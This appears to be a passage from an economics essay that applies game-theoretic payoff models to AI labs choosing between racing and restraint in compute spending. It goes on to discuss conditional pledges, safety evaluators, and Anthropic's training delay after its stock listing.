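The labs in Gan's baseline are in that situation. The next table shows the payoffs from Gan's formula for a lab with two rivals. Racing means putting 50 percent of computing power into research, and holding back means putting in 0.06 percent, the share that a common rule would set. Payoffs are multiples of the stake that a lab keeps if there is no disaster.

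| | Both rivals race | Both rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The lab races | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| The lab holds back | 0.34 | 1.59 |

A lab gains 0.66 by racing when its rivals hold back, and loses only 0.14 by holding back when they race. A mission worth more than 0.66 would keep it from racing against restrained rivals. But a lab with that mission would also hold back alone. Its rivals would then have no reason to adopt the mission, because they could race and still benefit from its restraint. A milder restraint, to a research share of 10 percent, has the same problem, because a lab then gains about 0.05 by racing against restrained rivals and loses about 0.02 by holding back alone.

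A lab could get around this by making its pledge conditional, so that it holds back only as long as its rivals do. The rivals would then choose between everyone holding back, worth 1.59 to each lab, and everyone racing, worth 0.48. Anthropic's policy since February depends on the size of its lead, not on its rivals' restraint, so it doesn't give them that choice. A conditional pledge would work only if labs could see soon enough that a rival had stopped holding back.

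The conditions are more plausible for safeguards. Governments and customers may judge AI labs by the least careful of them, as buyers judge employers in the wage version, and a lab gains less by skipping an audit than by pulling ahead in capability. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators looks like a rival following a leader, but the motive was probably different. Anthropic had committed itself to evaluators whatever the others did, so its promise didn't depend on OpenAI following. Competition for staff, which Amodei describes, and the prospect of regulation are simpler explanations. Albuquerque and Cabral suggest that a government can push a whole industry toward a mission by threatening to regulate unless every firm adopts it.

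Albuquerque and Cabral's model also needs missions that owners can't easily abandon. They admit that many people regard mission statements as cheap talk, and propose that shareholders vote on them. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how easily a lab can revise a promise. Anthropic has also gained many new shareholders since its stock market listing on November 19, and in Albuquerque and Cabral's view they accepted its mission when they bought the shares. Anthropic announced the six-week delay 11 days after the listing, which was an early test of whether the new shareholders had accepted the mission.

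According to Albuquerque and Cabral, companies that promise to cut carbon emissions tend to have low emissions already, so the promise may come from the firms that can keep it most cheaply. The same could be true of Anthropic, which has more customers than it can serve and may be able to sell some of the computing power freed by postponing a training run. A rival with idle chips would lose more from an equally long delay, and would be less likely to copy it.
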